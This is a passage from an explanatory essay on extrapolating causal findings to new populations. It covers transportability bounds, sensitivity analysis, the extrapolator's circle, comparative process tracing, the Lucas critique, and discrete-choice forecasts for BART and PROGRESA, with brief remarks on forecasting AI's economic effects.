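Jalaldoust and colleagues also trained classifiers to sort images of handwritten digits into those below five and those of five or more. They colored the digits so that color matched the right answer 90 percent of the time in one source and 80 percent in the other, and allowed this relationship to change in the target. A classifier trained in the ordinary way had a worst-case error rate of about 95 percent, far worse than guessing. Their own method reduced this to about 25 percent, the lowest error rate any classifier could guarantee. They acknowledge that the comparison is not quite fair, because only their method used the selection diagram, which showed that color was unreliable.

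These bounds can be narrow when the doubtful mechanisms matter little or when another source shares them. But the method puts no limit on how different a doubtful mechanism may be, so the success rate can again be anything from 0 to 1 if the outcome's mechanism is in doubt and no source shares it and the target has no data.

### Limiting how far a mechanism may shift

Someone who doubts that a mechanism is exactly the same in two places may still think it is similar. Suppose a study finds that each hour of therapy raises a recovery score by 2 points, and a researcher assumes that the figure in the target differs by no more than 0.5. Three hours of therapy would then raise the score in the target by 4.5 to 7.5 points. If she instead expects each hour to raise the score by 0.3 to 0.7 points more in the target than in the study, the range is 6.9 to 8.1 points.

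*Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to whole systems of linear equations, in which a change to one mechanism passes through to the others. The researcher specifies which mechanisms may differ and how far each coefficient and the distribution of the background causes may move. The method then looks for an adjustment to the source results that minimizes the error under the worst allowed shift. It also puts a certified interval around the adjusted result, which contains the target's value for every shift within the limits. The calculation needs neither a transport formula nor data from the target.

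Felekis and colleagues calculate two such intervals. The first is valid for a broad class of quantities but tends to be very wide. The second applies only to averages and similar quantities but is usually several times narrower.

The first simulation by Felekis and colleagues has a hidden common cause and a changed outcome mechanism, so no transport formula exists. The true coefficient was 0.5 higher in the target than in the source. They set the limit on shifts at 0.2, where the adjusted source data best matched observations from the target. When they also specified that the coefficient would rise by about 0.5, the narrower intervals contained both of the quantities they were testing. Without a specified direction, one of the two intervals ended at 1.72 and missed the true value of 1.80. Raising the limit to 0.5 corrected this but widened the interval.

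Two other simulations used no target data. Felekis and colleagues generated 100 possible targets for each and checked how many fell inside the intervals. When they built the intervals for shifts as large as those in the targets, the narrower intervals contained all or nearly all of them. When they built the intervals for shifts of 0.2 but the targets had shifts of up to 0.5, coverage fell to 61 and 89 percent for the two quantities in one simulation, and to 30 percent overall in one version of the other. High coverage at the right limit is a check on the mathematics and the software. It does not show whether real targets stay within the limits that researchers choose, because the simulated targets were generated to stay within the limit.

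The ecological test is closer to a real application. Tabell and colleagues (2026) had studied whether tree cover along urban streams in Portland affects dissolved oxygen in the water. Felekis and colleagues used 247 observations from several watersheds as the source and 100 from Fanno Creek as the target. They tried to predict oxygen levels in the creek if tree cover were 45, 50, 55 or 60 percent. Environmental conditions there differed from those in the source by 1.165 on the method's scale. The narrower intervals contained all four oxygen levels when the limit was set to 2 or more, and 2 was the smallest limit they tried that exceeded the actual difference.

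But the procedure for choosing a limit from observations, which had worked in the first simulation, selected 0.2 here. At that limit, the narrower intervals missed all four values. The procedure chose the smallest limit available because larger limits made the adjusted source data fit the creek's observations less well, although only a larger limit would have been safe.

The intervals also became wide. At a limit of 4, the narrower interval was about six times as wide as the typical value it was supposed to contain. Felekis and colleagues count an interval as informative if it is less than ten times as wide as that value, a generous standard for anyone who has to make a decision. In addition, nobody changed the tree cover at Fanno Creek. The "true" values come from a linear model fitted to the data, so the test shows only that the intervals can contain the model's estimate of the effect of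 planting trees, which may differ from the actual effect.

The researcher therefore has to specify the size of the allowed shift. Felekis and colleagues say that this must come from knowledge of the subject when there are no target data. She could look at how much the mechanism has varied among past cases, but this assumes that the target is no more unusual than they were. The intervals also leave out error in the source model, and the method assumes linear equations and a known diagram.

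Even a few outcomes from the target make it possible to estimate how similar the two populations are. In 164 of the 184 Bayesian methods that Wang and colleagues reviewed, the weight on the source depends on how well its results agree with those from the target. The other 20 fix the weight in advance. One popular method, the power prior, counts each source case as a fraction of a case. Suppose that 30 of 100 source patients recover and 6 of 10 target patients do. Ignoring the source gives a recovery rate of 60 percent, and pooling everyone gives 33 percent. If each source patient counts as a fifth of a patient, the estimate is 12 out of 30, or 40 percent.

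### An unmeasured variable that changes the effect

A researcher may have a formula and all the data it requires, but suspect that some unrecorded variable changes the effect of the treatment and is more common in one population than in the other. *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (Asiaee, Pal and Huling, 2026) gives three examples for a heart drug: genetic variants, access to other care, and how faithfully patients take their medicine.

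They show that under a linear model

effect in the target = adjusted estimate + β × Δ

where β is the change in the treatment's effect when the unmeasured variable rises by one unit, and Δ is the difference between the variable's average in the target and in the trial, among people with the same recorded characteristics. (If these vary from one kind of person to another, the last term is the average of their product over the target.) The error is zero if either factor is zero. This deals with part of Huitfeldt and colleagues' complaint about selection diagrams, because β is zero for a cause of the outcome, such as diet, that doesn't change what the treatment does.

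In the age example, the adjusted estimate for New York was 6.8 points. Suppose that the treatment's effect is 4 points larger for people who take it faithfully, and that among people of the same age, the share who do so differs between the cities by at most 20 percentage points. The error is then at most 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 points, so the effect in New York is between 6.0 and 7.6 points. For a 20-point difference in faithful use to reduce the effect to zero, faithful use would have to increase the treatment's effect by 34 points, since 34 × 0.2 = 6.8. A critic who thinks the treatment might be useless in New York would have to name a variable that matters that much, or explain why the cities differ more than the researcher supposed.

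It is often hard to say what counts as a large value of β or Δ, so Asiaee and colleagues also express them as shares of the variation that the recorded characteristics leave unexplained. A researcher can then ask whether a missing variable as important as age, for example, would overturn her conclusion. In their simulations, the resulting bounds contained the true effect about as often as they were supposed to, and were conservative when the model was wrong. The comparison with age is only a guide, however, because the missing variable may matter more than anything the researcher recorded.

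The method also requires overlap between trial and target, and data on the characteristics of people in the target. It is less useful when the two differ completely. Suppose the unmeasured variable is whether a technology can do cognitive work, and it equals 0 for every past technology and 1 for advanced AI. Then Δ is 1 and the possible error is β, the amount by which that ability changes the effect and the quantity the forecaster originally wanted to know.

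### When the diagram changes

Felekis and colleagues also assume a shared diagram, so their method allows existing arrows to become stronger or weaker but doesn't consider new ones.

A researcher can sometimes transport a result even when an arrow exists in only one of the two populations. Suppose that doctors in New York invite treated patients to extra checkups. Doctors in Los Angeles do not, though some patients there have checkups for unrelated reasons, so the arrow from treatment to checkups exists only in New York. The researcher can still draw the arrow in a shared diagram, treat the Los Angeles equation for checkups as one in which treatment has no effect, and add a selection node at checkups. If no hidden causes interfere, she can then use the same formula as for the biomarker. Suppose that 50 percent of treated patients in Los Angeles recover without checkups and 70 percent recover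 with them, and that 80 percent of treated New Yorkers have checkups. If everyone in New York took the treatment, the recovery rate there would be 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 66 percent.

The answer becomes much less precise as information goes missing. If nobody has recorded how many treated New Yorkers have checkups, the rate could be anywhere from 50 to 70 percent. If that figure is available but nobody in Los Angeles ever had a checkup, the trial contains no evidence about what checkups do, and the range is 10 to 90 percent. If both the figure and the evidence are missing, the range is 0 to 100 percent. If nobody has observed the target and it has a new variable as well as a new arrow, the researcher can conclude nothing about it from the source unless she knows something about how the new part works.

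Selection diagrams do not allow arrows to form a loop. AI that speeds up AI research would create one, because the diagram would need an arrow from the technology back to the research that improves it. A forecaster can remove the loop by drawing each year's technology as a separate variable, but she still has to estimate how much the technology speeds up research.

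## Tracing mechanisms and the extrapolator's circle

A forecaster who has neither a transport formula nor data from the target can still argue that the same mechanism operates in source and target. Critics reply that to show this, she would have to learn so much about the target that she would no longer need the source. This objection, called the extrapolator's circle, grew out of a dispute about animal experiments.

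### The circle, premise by premise

LaFollette and Shanks (1995), in *Two Models of Models in Biomedical Research*, asked when an experiment on rats or mice can reveal the causes of a disease in people. They answered that the animals and people must share some causal properties, that those properties must be causally connected to whatever the researcher wants to predict, and that no other difference between the species can change the result.

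The third condition causes the trouble. Rats and mice are close relatives, yet tests of whether a chemical causes cancer give the same answer in both for only 70 percent of chemicals. For cancers at a particular site in the body, the figure is 51 percent. LaFollette and Shanks argue that a researcher can be confident that people and an animal are alike in the relevant ways only after testing people, and the main reason for using animals was to avoid such tests. The argument runs as follows:

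1. A result from the source supports a conclusion about the target only if the relevant mechanism is alike in both.
2. A researcher can show that it is alike only by finding out how the mechanism works in the target.
3. Once she knows how it works in the target, she can work out the effect there without the source.
4. The source result is therefore either unsupported or unnecessary.

Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, gives a simple example. Suppose X affects Y through Z in the source. To check that the target has the same mechanism, a researcher might confirm that X affects Z and Z affects Y there, but then she already knows that X affects Y in the target.

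In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Steel drew a requirement for a good method from the circle. The method must let a researcher use partial information about the target, which would not settle the question by itself, to judge whether the source is suitable. *Models and mechanisms* adds that the method must also work even when source and target differ in ways that matter.

One way to avoid the circle is to ignore mechanisms and rely on a test's track record. The philosopher Ronald Giere pointed out that all of the roughly thirty chemicals known to cause cancer in people also cause it in laboratory rats at high doses. LaFollette and Shanks replied that in one set of tests, rats also developed cancer from 19 of 20 chemicals that probably do not cause it in people. A test with that record is almost useless. If 10 percent of all chemicals cause cancer in people, a positive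 result in rats would raise the probability that a particular chemical does so from 10 percent to about 10.5 percent. Even a good record might apply only to chemicals that resemble the ones already tested.

Steel's own solution is to deny the second premise. A researcher may not need to learn the whole mechanism in the target if she can find one part of it that reveals enough about the rest.

### Rats, mice and people

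Steel calls his method comparative process tracing. The researcher first works out the mechanism in the source, step by step. She then compares source and target only at the stages where they are likely to differ and where a difference would affect the outcome.

His main example is aflatoxin B1, a poison from molds that grow on peanuts and other foods. Animal species respond to it very differently. Eaton, Williams and Coulombe (2025), in *Species Differences in the Biotransformation of Aflatoxin B1*, describe an experiment in which 70 percent of trout developed liver tumors on a diet containing 8 parts per billion. Rats also developed tumors, and more of them at higher doses. A standard strain of laboratory mice developed none, even at 150,000 parts per billion. A toxicologist who wanted to know whether aflatoxin causes liver cancer in people therefore had to decide whether people were more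 like rats or mice.

Aflatoxin is harmless until enzymes in the liver convert it into a reactive compound called an epoxide. The epoxide can attach to DNA, forming an adduct, and this damage can lead to mutations and then to a tumor. But the liver can also neutralize the epoxide by binding it to the molecule glutathione.

Mice are resistant because their livers neutralize the epoxide very efficiently, according to the review *Aflatoxin B1*. Human liver cells have little capacity to do this. In the experiments that Eaton and colleagues review, liver extracts from mice also produced the epoxide almost twice as fast as those from rats and about five times as fast as those from people. Comparing the three species on this first step alone would therefore wrongly suggest that mice are the most vulnerable.

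Steel therefore compares the species at a later stage of the mechanism. Suppose, with invented numbers, that out of every 100 molecules of aflatoxin, mice convert 50 into the epoxide and neutralize 49 of those, which leaves 1 to damage DNA by forming an adduct. Rats convert 25 and neutralize 15, leaving 10. People convert 10 and neutralize 2, leaving 8. Someone could see that people are closer to rats than to mice by counting adducts alone, because earlier differences can affect the tumors only by changing the number of adducts. Steel concludes that the rat is a better guide than the mouse.

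The shortcut works only if the chosen stage is a bottleneck, meaning that the cause has no other route to the outcome. If aflatoxin also caused tumors without damaging DNA, counting adducts would miss that route. The researcher also has to assume that the last step, from adducts to tumors, works the same way in both species. A species that was better at repairing its DNA would get fewer tumors from the same number of adducts.

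*Comparative process tracing*, Russo's (2009) review of Steel's book, summarizes his formal result, which also requires that the mechanism contain no routes that push the outcome in opposite directions. Otherwise, blocking the harmful route in some people could leave only a protective one, and the effect would reverse. When every route pushes the same way, the cause raises the outcome in the target as long as the mechanism is intact in at least some of the target's members.

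This supports only the conclusion that aflatoxin causes some liver cancer in people, not how much. The adduct comparison would be a poor basis for estimating the amount, because *Aflatoxin B1* reports that rat liver cells have the most adducts of the three species. A toxicologist who applied the rats' cancer rate to people would probably overestimate the danger.

Russo objects that Steel's result establishes only that the cause matters in the target. Several mechanisms could produce the same pattern there, so the researcher doesn't know which one is operating. That would be a problem for someone designing a drug to interrupt the process, though not for someone who only wants to know whether aflatoxin is dangerous.

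### When the cause has not yet reached the target

People had been eating aflatoxin long before anyone studied it in rats. Those with more exposure had more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes the same disease. The rat experiments helped show that aflatoxin was partly responsible for cancers that had already occurred. Khosrowi calls this attributive extrapolation. He argues that Steel's method is much less useful for predictive extrapolation, where neither the cause nor its effect has yet occurred in the target.

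His example is a program that gives out insecticide-treated bed nets. The nets prevent malaria only if people hang them properly, and in some places people have used them for fishing. To compare mechanisms, a researcher would check whether households that receive nets hang them, and whether those that hang them get less malaria. In a region where nobody has ever handed out nets, no household has one, so no amount of survey data from that region could reveal how the mechanism would work there. Handing out some nets to find out would answer the original question directly, which brings back the extrapolator's circle.

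Khosrowi allows that prediction may still be possible. A researcher can test parts of the mechanism separately, for example by catching mosquitoes in the region and checking whether the insecticide kills them. She can also ask people what they would do with a free net. Their answers may be wrong, because they may be overconfident or say whatever they think will get them a net. Khosrowi therefore recommends combining several sources and asking people about their neighbors as well as themselves.

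Suppose that sleeping under a properly hung net lowered a person's yearly risk of malaria by 20 percentage points in the source, that the insecticide works equally well on the target's mosquitoes, and that other conditions are similar. If the researcher knows nothing about how people in the target will use the nets, the program could lower the average risk by anything from 0 to 20 points. If she estimates from interviews that between 30 and 70 percent of people would sleep under a properly hung net, the range narrows to 6 to 14 points. Her forecast still depends on the source result, since a reduction of only 5 points there would have made the range 1.5 to 3.5 points.

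In this case, Khosrowi's objection only limits how precise the forecast can be. The forecaster can still say that the nets will help, and very roughly how much, because she can test or ask about each doubtful step before anyone hands out nets.

The conditions in a test of a separate part may not match those in the target. Two enzymes produce most of the aflatoxin epoxide in the human liver. Eaton and colleagues conclude that one of them accounts for over 95 percent of this production at the low concentrations that result from food, while the other dominates at high ones. One group that tested only high concentrations had identified the second enzyme as the more important. The comparison between mice, rats and people also used a concentration over a thousand times higher than people are likely to encounter, so the fivefold difference may not hold at ordinary doses.

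Predictions about untried interventions sometimes succeed. Russo mentions the auctions of broadcasting licenses that the US Federal Communications Commission designed in 1993 and 1994. Researchers tested several designs in the laboratory, and the one the commission chose produced the results they expected. But the commission wrote the rules of the real auction, so it could make the target resemble the experiment. Someone forecasting the effects of a new technology on a whole economy can't do that. *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing* (2022) suggests that some extrapolation may not need process tracing, although it calls Steel's account the best so far.

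The objection is much harder to answer when the intervention changes the mechanism itself. Steel calls such interventions structure-altering. Economists call a version of this problem the Lucas critique. People change how they make decisions when policy changes, so a model fitted to their old behavior may fail. Economists therefore look for policy-invariant parameters, such as tastes. If free nets created a market in which families sold them to fishermen, earlier interviews might not reveal it. Advanced AI could alter the mechanism if it took over the work of reorganizing firms, and a forecaster who had tested every part of the old mechanism could still be wrong.

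### Does transportability theory go around the same circle?

Khosrowi thinks transportability theory often faces the extrapolator's circle too. In his later paper, he calls Bareinboim and Pearl's approach the most demanding of the existing strategies, because researchers must know enough to represent both populations with the same causal diagram. He adds that this knowledge might often be enough on its own to work out the effect in the target.

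Trivially transportable cases do not need the source experiment. In other cases the diagram is not enough, because it shows which variables affect which but not by how much. A researcher could know the full diagram for Los Angeles and New York and still need the trial to learn how much the treatment helps people of each age. If a hidden cause affects who gets treated in New York, she could not learn this from observations there either.

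The circle returns when the researcher has to justify her diagram. In an example from Khosrowi's earlier paper, smaller classes help students more when teachers are better. Suppose that reducing class sizes raises test scores by 2 points, plus 1 point for each unit of teacher quality. Where average quality is 6, scores rise by 8 points. Where it is 3, reweighting for quality predicts a rise of 5 points. But this assumes that each unit of quality adds 1 point in both places. If it adds only half a point in the target, scores will rise by 3.5 points.

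In a selection diagram, the researcher makes this assumption by leaving out the selection node at test scores. She could check it most directly by changing class sizes in the target for teachers of different quality, but she would then learn the effect she wanted to predict.

The theory is not circular, because the source experiment can still supply numbers that the target cannot. But if only an experiment in the target could show that the mechanisms are shared, the researcher is in the same position as LaFollette and Shanks's toxicologist. The researcher can avoid the circle if the evidence for shared mechanisms comes from elsewhere, such as well-established chemistry, tests of separate parts or the experience of several other populations.

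### One nutrition program in two countries

A mechanism can also be present in the target but lack something it needs. Striking a match lights it only if there is oxygen. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright calls such conditions support factors. A trial may show that a cause works in one place without revealing which support factors were there, because nobody thought to record them.

Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie illustrate the problem in *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012) with two projects supported by the World Bank. The Tamil Nadu Integrated Nutrition Project, which began in southern India in 1980, gave extra food to underweight young children and taught their mothers about nutrition. Malnutrition fell, and many people considered the project a success. In 1995, Bangladesh started a similar program, the Bangladesh Integrated Nutrition Project, but its results were much more disappointing.

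The explanation that Cartwright and Hardie favor comes from a World Bank evaluation led by the economist Howard White. The project taught mothers, but in rural Bangladesh men usually did the shopping. In households where a woman lived with her husband's parents, her mother-in-law often decided how to divide the food. A mother could therefore learn what her child should eat without being able to act on it. In Cartwright and Hardie's account, mothers in Tamil Nadu had much more control over both the shopping and how food was divided.

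Suppose the lessons reduce malnutrition by 10 percentage points in families where the mother chooses and shares out the food, and do nothing in other families. If 80 percent of families in the source are of the first kind, but only 20 percent in the target, the program reduces malnutrition by 8 points overall in the source and 2 in the target, even though the lessons work the same way in both places. A researcher who knew about this support factor could reweight for it as she would for age, using weights from a household survey done before the program started.

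Evaluators disagree about how badly the Bangladeshi project did. A study for Save the Children compared areas with and without the project and found no clear difference in child malnutrition, but White and his colleagues found a small improvement. The reason for the disappointing results is also unclear. White found that in the more conservative areas, women who lived with their mothers-in-law were less likely to take part, which fits the explanation. But only a minority of mothers lived in such households, and the project had other problems, such as families giving a child the project's food in place of its usual meals. Neither project was a randomized trial, so the size of the success in Tamil Nadu is also open to question.

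Even so, the example shows why a forecaster should ask who does what at each step. "Mothers" accurately described the people the lessons had to reach in Tamil Nadu, but not in Bangladesh.

### Mechanisms that fit everything

A better description would have been "whoever buys and shares out the children's food." This principle is more abstract than the one about mothers and could be true in both places, but the organizers would have to find out who those people were before they could act on it. Cartwright and Hardie recommend searching for a description at the right level of abstraction in this way.

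It is easy to describe a mechanism so loosely that it applies everywhere and predicts almost nothing. For example, "information helps people make better decisions" may be true in both Tamil Nadu and Bangladesh, but it gives no reason to expect different results in the two places.

Biologists face the same problem when they reason from what an organ does to how it does it. Pigs, rats and people can all break down phenol, but LaFollette and Shanks report that pigs process 95 percent of it by a chemical route that accounts for only 12 percent in people. A researcher who inferred a shared process from the shared function would get the human figure badly wrong.

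Khosrowi explains in his later paper why a vague conclusion makes little use of the source. A forecaster who claims only that an intervention will have some effect would probably have reached the same conclusion if the source experiment had found an effect half or twice as large. But a very precise conclusion may require so much information about the target that the source again adds little. He therefore treats the circle as a matter of degree and asks how much the conclusion would change if the source evidence were different.

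The principle that new technologies pay off only after firms adapt to them is much too loose for forecasting the effects of AI. It fits electric motors and computers, and it will fit advanced AI whether firms take two years to adapt or forty. The explanation that factories had to replace buildings designed around a central steam engine is specific enough to predict a long delay, but it doesn't apply to software. A useful description has to be more specific than the first and more general than the second. One candidate is that firms gain little from a technology until they change how they divide up work, and that these changes are slow because people have to plan and negotiate them. A forecaster can check whether this was true in the past and ask whether AI systems would do the planning instead of people.

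A good test of a mechanism's description is whether it explains differences among the source cases. If it explains one technology's delay but would have explained immediate success equally well, it is too loose to use in a forecast.

### Four questions for a proposed mechanism

The four questions below are a synthesis of these arguments. Neither Steel, Khosrowi nor Cartwright proposes them as a list.

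1. **What shows that the mechanism operated in the past?** It is not enough that the outcome occurred. There should be evidence of the steps in between, such as adducts in the livers of exposed animals, or records showing that families bought different food after the lessons. If a rival mechanism would have left the same traces, the forecaster should keep both and see whether they give different predictions.
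2. **Which support factors did it need?** Cases in which the cause was present but the effect was weak or missing are the most informative, because something was probably lacking. A forecaster who studies only successes, like someone who had seen only Tamil Nadu, may take a support factor for granted.
3. **Which of them may be missing in the target?** For each one, she should say whether she has evidence that it is present, evidence that it is absent, or no evidence. If she has none, she should give a range that covers both possibilities. She also has to ask whether the intervention could remove a support factor that is there now.
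4. **What early observation would reveal that?** The observation should come from a step before the final outcome, so that it arrives in time to change the forecast. In Bangladesh, organizers could have checked within weeks whether the people who attended the lessons were the ones who bought the food. Before making the check, the forecaster should write down which result would lead her to give up the mechanism, because it is easy to explain away a bad result afterwards by describing the mechanism more loosely.

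## Predicting responses to options never offered before

Khosrowi's bed-net researcher could ask people what they would do with a free net, but economists often prefer to infer the answer from choices people have already made. Predicting the effect of something nobody has tried is the hardest of Heckman's three tasks. Economists usually start by using past behavior to estimate policy-invariant parameters, which are quantities such as tastes or technical constraints that stay the same when policy or the available options change. They then calculate what people with those tastes and constraints would choose if they had the new option.

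### Relationships that survive a change

The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo explained in 1944 why only some relationships are suitable for predicting responses to new options. Someone driving on a flat, dry road can record how fast a car goes at each position of the gas pedal. The record is enough for driving at a chosen speed, but it may become useless once some part of the car changes, even though the physical laws behind it still hold. Haavelmo called a relationship autonomous to the extent that it continues to hold when other parts of the system change.

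Hünermund and Bareinboim credit the later economists Robert Strotz and Herman Wold (1960) with first describing an intervention as "wiping out" an equation. The notation do(x) now represents this operation, which makes sense only if the remaining equations are autonomous.

Jacob Marschak (1953) used the example of a monopolist to ask how much an economist has to know to advise on a tax. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each unit costs $20 to make and that the firm can sell q units at a price of 100 − q dollars. Its profit is highest at 40 units. If the tax has always been zero and will stay at zero, the record of past output is enough to predict future output. If the government is considering a first tax of $20 a unit, that record contains no example of the tax's effect, but an economist who knows the firm's costs and its customers' demand can calculate that output will fall to 30 units.

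She might also notice that a $20 tax affects the firm the same way as a $20 rise in production costs. If costs once rose by that much, she can use how the firm responded to predict its response to the tax.

### The Lucas critique

In the early 1970s, many economists used large statistical models to compare policies. Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) argued that these comparisons were invalid. The equations in such a model describe how people make decisions, such as how much of their income to spend. People decide in whatever way suits the conditions they expect. A new policy changes those conditions, which changes how people decide and so changes the coefficients in the equations. A model fitted under the old policy therefore gives the wrong answer about the new one, even if it fitted the past well and made good short-term forecasts.

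Lucas's best-known example concerns inflation and unemployment. Inflation had tended to be higher when unemployment was low, a pattern known as the Phillips curve. The models implied that a government could keep unemployment down permanently by accepting more inflation.

Lucas imagined producers in many separate markets, who each see the price of their own product but not the general price level. When a producer's price rises, customers may want more of her product, which is a reason to make more of it. Or all prices may be rising, which is not. Since she can't tell which it is, she increases output a little. Across the economy this gives

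output = normal output + θβ × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

where β measures how readily producers shift work from one period to another, and θ is the weight they give to the first explanation.

Suppose θβ is 0.5, inflation has varied between 0 and 4 percent, and people expect the average of 2 percent. Output is 1 percent above normal in years when inflation is 4 percent and 1 percent below when it is 0. Unemployment moves the other way, because firms need more workers to produce more. An economist who fits a line to these records will predict that inflation of 6 percent would keep output 2 percent above normal. It might do so for a year or two, but once people expect 6 percent, output and unemployment return to normal.

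The slope of the line can change too. Lucas shows that θ = τ² / (σ² + τ²), where τ² is the variance of individual prices around the general level and σ² is the variance of the general level around what people expected. If the two are equal, θ is a half. If erratic policy then triples σ², θ falls to a quarter, because producers learn that a higher price usually means inflation. Lucas expected β to be fairly stable, since it depends on tastes and technology, and he saw no reason for τ² to vary with policy. That makes β and τ² candidates for policy-invariant parameters, but the slope of the Phillips curve also depends on σ², which policy affects.

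The resulting errors can be large. In another of Lucas's examples, the government gives firms a tax credit for buying equipment. Firms that expect the credit to end soon will hurry to use it. He calculated that a credit that was typically off for five years and on for one could, while on, raise investment about 4.5 times as much as a permanent credit would. He thought the ratio would probably be somewhat smaller in a model where firms adjusted more slowly.

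Lucas believed economists could still predict the response to a lasting rule that the government had announced and people understood. He thought responses to an improvised measure were harder to predict, because nobody could be sure what people expected to happen next. He doubted that anyone could reconstruct what firms had expected of the 1962 investment credit, because it was new.

His argument shows that coefficients can change, but not how much they have changed in a particular case. Keynesian economists questioned whether such changes explained why inflation and unemployment both rose in the 1970s.

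### Forecasting BART's riders

Around 1970, the San Francisco area was building an electric railway, Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART). Transport planners mostly used gravity models, in which travel between two districts increases with their size and decreases with the travel time between them. These models poorly predicted how many people would switch to a new kind of transport. In *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*, McFadden (2002) describes how he tried to do better by modeling individual travelers. Economists had usually treated a market as one representative consumer, as McFadden noted in his Nobel lecture, *Economic Choices* (2000). But each commuter chooses either the car or the bus, and different commuters choose differently.

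In his model, each option i has a value V_i that depends on measured attributes such as time and cost. Each person's preference also has a part that the researcher cannot see. If those unseen parts are independent and follow a certain bell-shaped distribution, the probability that someone chooses option i is

P(i) = exp(V_i) / Σ_j exp(V_j)

where the sum runs over all the available options. This is the logit formula.

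Suppose past choices show that each minute of travel lowers V by 0.05 and each dollar lowers it by 0.5, so commuters will pay 10 cents to save a minute. Driving takes 20 minutes and costs $2, so V = −2. The bus takes 50 minutes and costs $1, so V = −3. The formula predicts that 73 percent will drive and 27 percent will take the bus. Suppose a planned train will take 40 minutes and cost $2. Nobody has ever ridden it, but the same weights give it a V of −3. With three options, the formula predicts that 58 percent will drive, 21 percent will take the bus and 21 percent will take the train.

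McFadden's real model used more detailed descriptions of each trip. His team surveyed commuters in 1972 and 1973, before BART was running, and interviewed the same people again in 1975. The forecast and actual shares of trips to work were as follows.

| Way of getting to work | Forecast | Actual | Error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% | +0.1 |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% | +2.7 |
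| Carpool | 22.9% | 21.7% | +1.2 |
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% | −4.1 |

The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15 percent of work trips. According to ACCESS Magazine (2016), BART's own initial forecast was 258,500 riders in 1975, about twice the actual 131,400.

McFadden admits that his team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons." They overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport, and so underestimated how much it mattered whether people could reach BART by car or bus. These errors seem to have largely canceled out in the BART total. The forecasts for the other three modes of travel were off by 1 to 4 percentage points, which is a better guide to the model's accuracy than the 0.1-point error for BART. Even if the model had overestimated BART use by the same proportion as bus use, it would have predicted about 7.6 percent, much closer to the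 actual figure than the official forecast was.

### A school subsidy in Mexico

In 1997 the Mexican government began a program called PROGRESA, which paid poor rural families if their children attended school regularly. To evaluate the program, it randomly assigned 320 villages to receive it and 186 to a control group. Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, tried to predict the result without using data from families receiving the subsidy. They fitted their model to the control families, and to families in the program villages before the payments began.

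School was free, so these data contained no variation in its price. But a child who goes to school gives up the chance to earn a wage, and wages differed between families. Todd and Wolpin explain the idea with a simple model in which parents choose only between school and work for one child. The probability that they choose school is

P(school) = 1 − Φ((w − b − α) / σ)

where w is the wage the child could earn, b is the subsidy, α is the average value that parents place on schooling, σ measures how much that value varies, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Before the program, b was zero for everyone, but differences in w were enough to estimate α and σ. The model treats a peso of subsidy like a peso less in lost wages, just as Marschak's economist could treat a tax like a rise in costs.

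For example, suppose 75 percent of children attend school in places where they could earn 60 pesos a week by working instead, and 60 percent attend where they could earn 80. A subsidy of 20 pesos a week for attending school would reduce what families in the second group give up from 80 pesos to 60. Attendance there should rise from 60 to 75 percent, provided the families are otherwise alike.

In the full model, a couple decides each year whether to have another child and whether each of their children should go to school, work for pay or stay at home, taking later years into account. The model also allows for three types of family with different preferences and earning power.

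For children aged 12 to 15 in families offered the subsidy, the predicted and actual attendance rates were 74.9 and 74.4 percent for girls, and 77.1 and 76.3 percent for boys. These figures overstate the model's accuracy, because most of the children would have attended without the subsidy. The change in attendance is a harder test. For girls in the subsidy villages, the model predicted a rise of 10.1 percentage points, and the experiment gave estimates between 7.9 and 10.3, depending on which groups Todd and Wolpin compared. For boys, the model predicted a similar rise, but the experimental estimates were smaller and mostly indistinguishable from zero.

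As with BART, errors may have canceled out. For families without the subsidy, the model tended to underestimate this age group's attendance by a few points. If the same was true of the families who later received it, the model must have exaggerated the effect of the subsidy to come so close to their actual attendance. It also did worse for children who had finished sixth grade but were behind for their age, overestimating attendance by 7.2 points for girls and 8.4 for boys. But the experimental estimates for these smaller groups are imprecise.

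Todd and Wolpin then used the model to compare programs the experiment had not included. The original subsidy, if available throughout a family's life, would add 0.54 years to the average girl's schooling. Half the subsidy would add 0.27 years, and twice the subsidy would add about one year. Paying only for sixth grade and above, with larger payments at the same total cost, would increase the original subsidy's gain by about a quarter. An unconditional payment of 5,000 pesos a year would achieve only a fifth as much as the original subsidy at roughly ten times the cost. The experiment supports the predictions better for programs close to the original than for very different ones.

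### Familiar attributes and unchanged choosers

Both forecasts described the new option as a new combination of things people had already chosen between. Commuters had often traded time against money before BART opened. Mexican parents who had never received a school subsidy had still decided whether a child's wage was worth more to them than a year of school.

The people making the choices also stayed the same. McFadden interviewed the same commuters before and after BART opened, and the Mexican government assigned villages at random, so the families with and without the subsidy should have had similar preferences. Khosrowi distinguishes between populations that differ in the values of their variables, in the parameters that determine how strongly those variables act, and in the structure of the mechanism. In these two cases only the values had to change. The train changed travel times and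 costs, and the subsidy changed what families gave up by sending a child to school.

Other conditions can also change over longer periods. About thirty years after BART opened, it carried some 313,000 one-way trips per weekday. ACCESS Magazine attributes this partly to a 34 percent rise in the district's population, new routes and worsening traffic. These changes are not part of how commuters value time and money, so even a good model of those preferences would not have predicted them.

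The same method could help predict how firms will use advanced AI for a familiar task. Managers already choose between employees, contractors and software that differ in price, speed and reliability, and their choices show how they weigh these attributes. An AI system with a known price and error rate would be another combination of them. But past choices can't be used to estimate how managers would value an attribute that no earlier option had. McFadden suggests asking people detailed questions about hypothetical choices to find out how they perceive innovative products. Neither managers' answers nor their past choices would help if firms let AI systems make the purchasing decisions, because managers would no longer be choosing.

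### The shape of the curve

Critics object that the prediction often comes from the formula rather than the data. A well-known example is logit's flawed assumption that a new option takes customers from all the existing ones in proportion to their shares, however similar or different the options are. Suppose the commuters above are offered a second bus instead of a train, and it differs from the first bus only in color. Its V is −3, the same as the train's, so logit again predicts that 21 percent will take it and that driving will fall from 73 to 58 percent, even though drivers would have no reason to switch.

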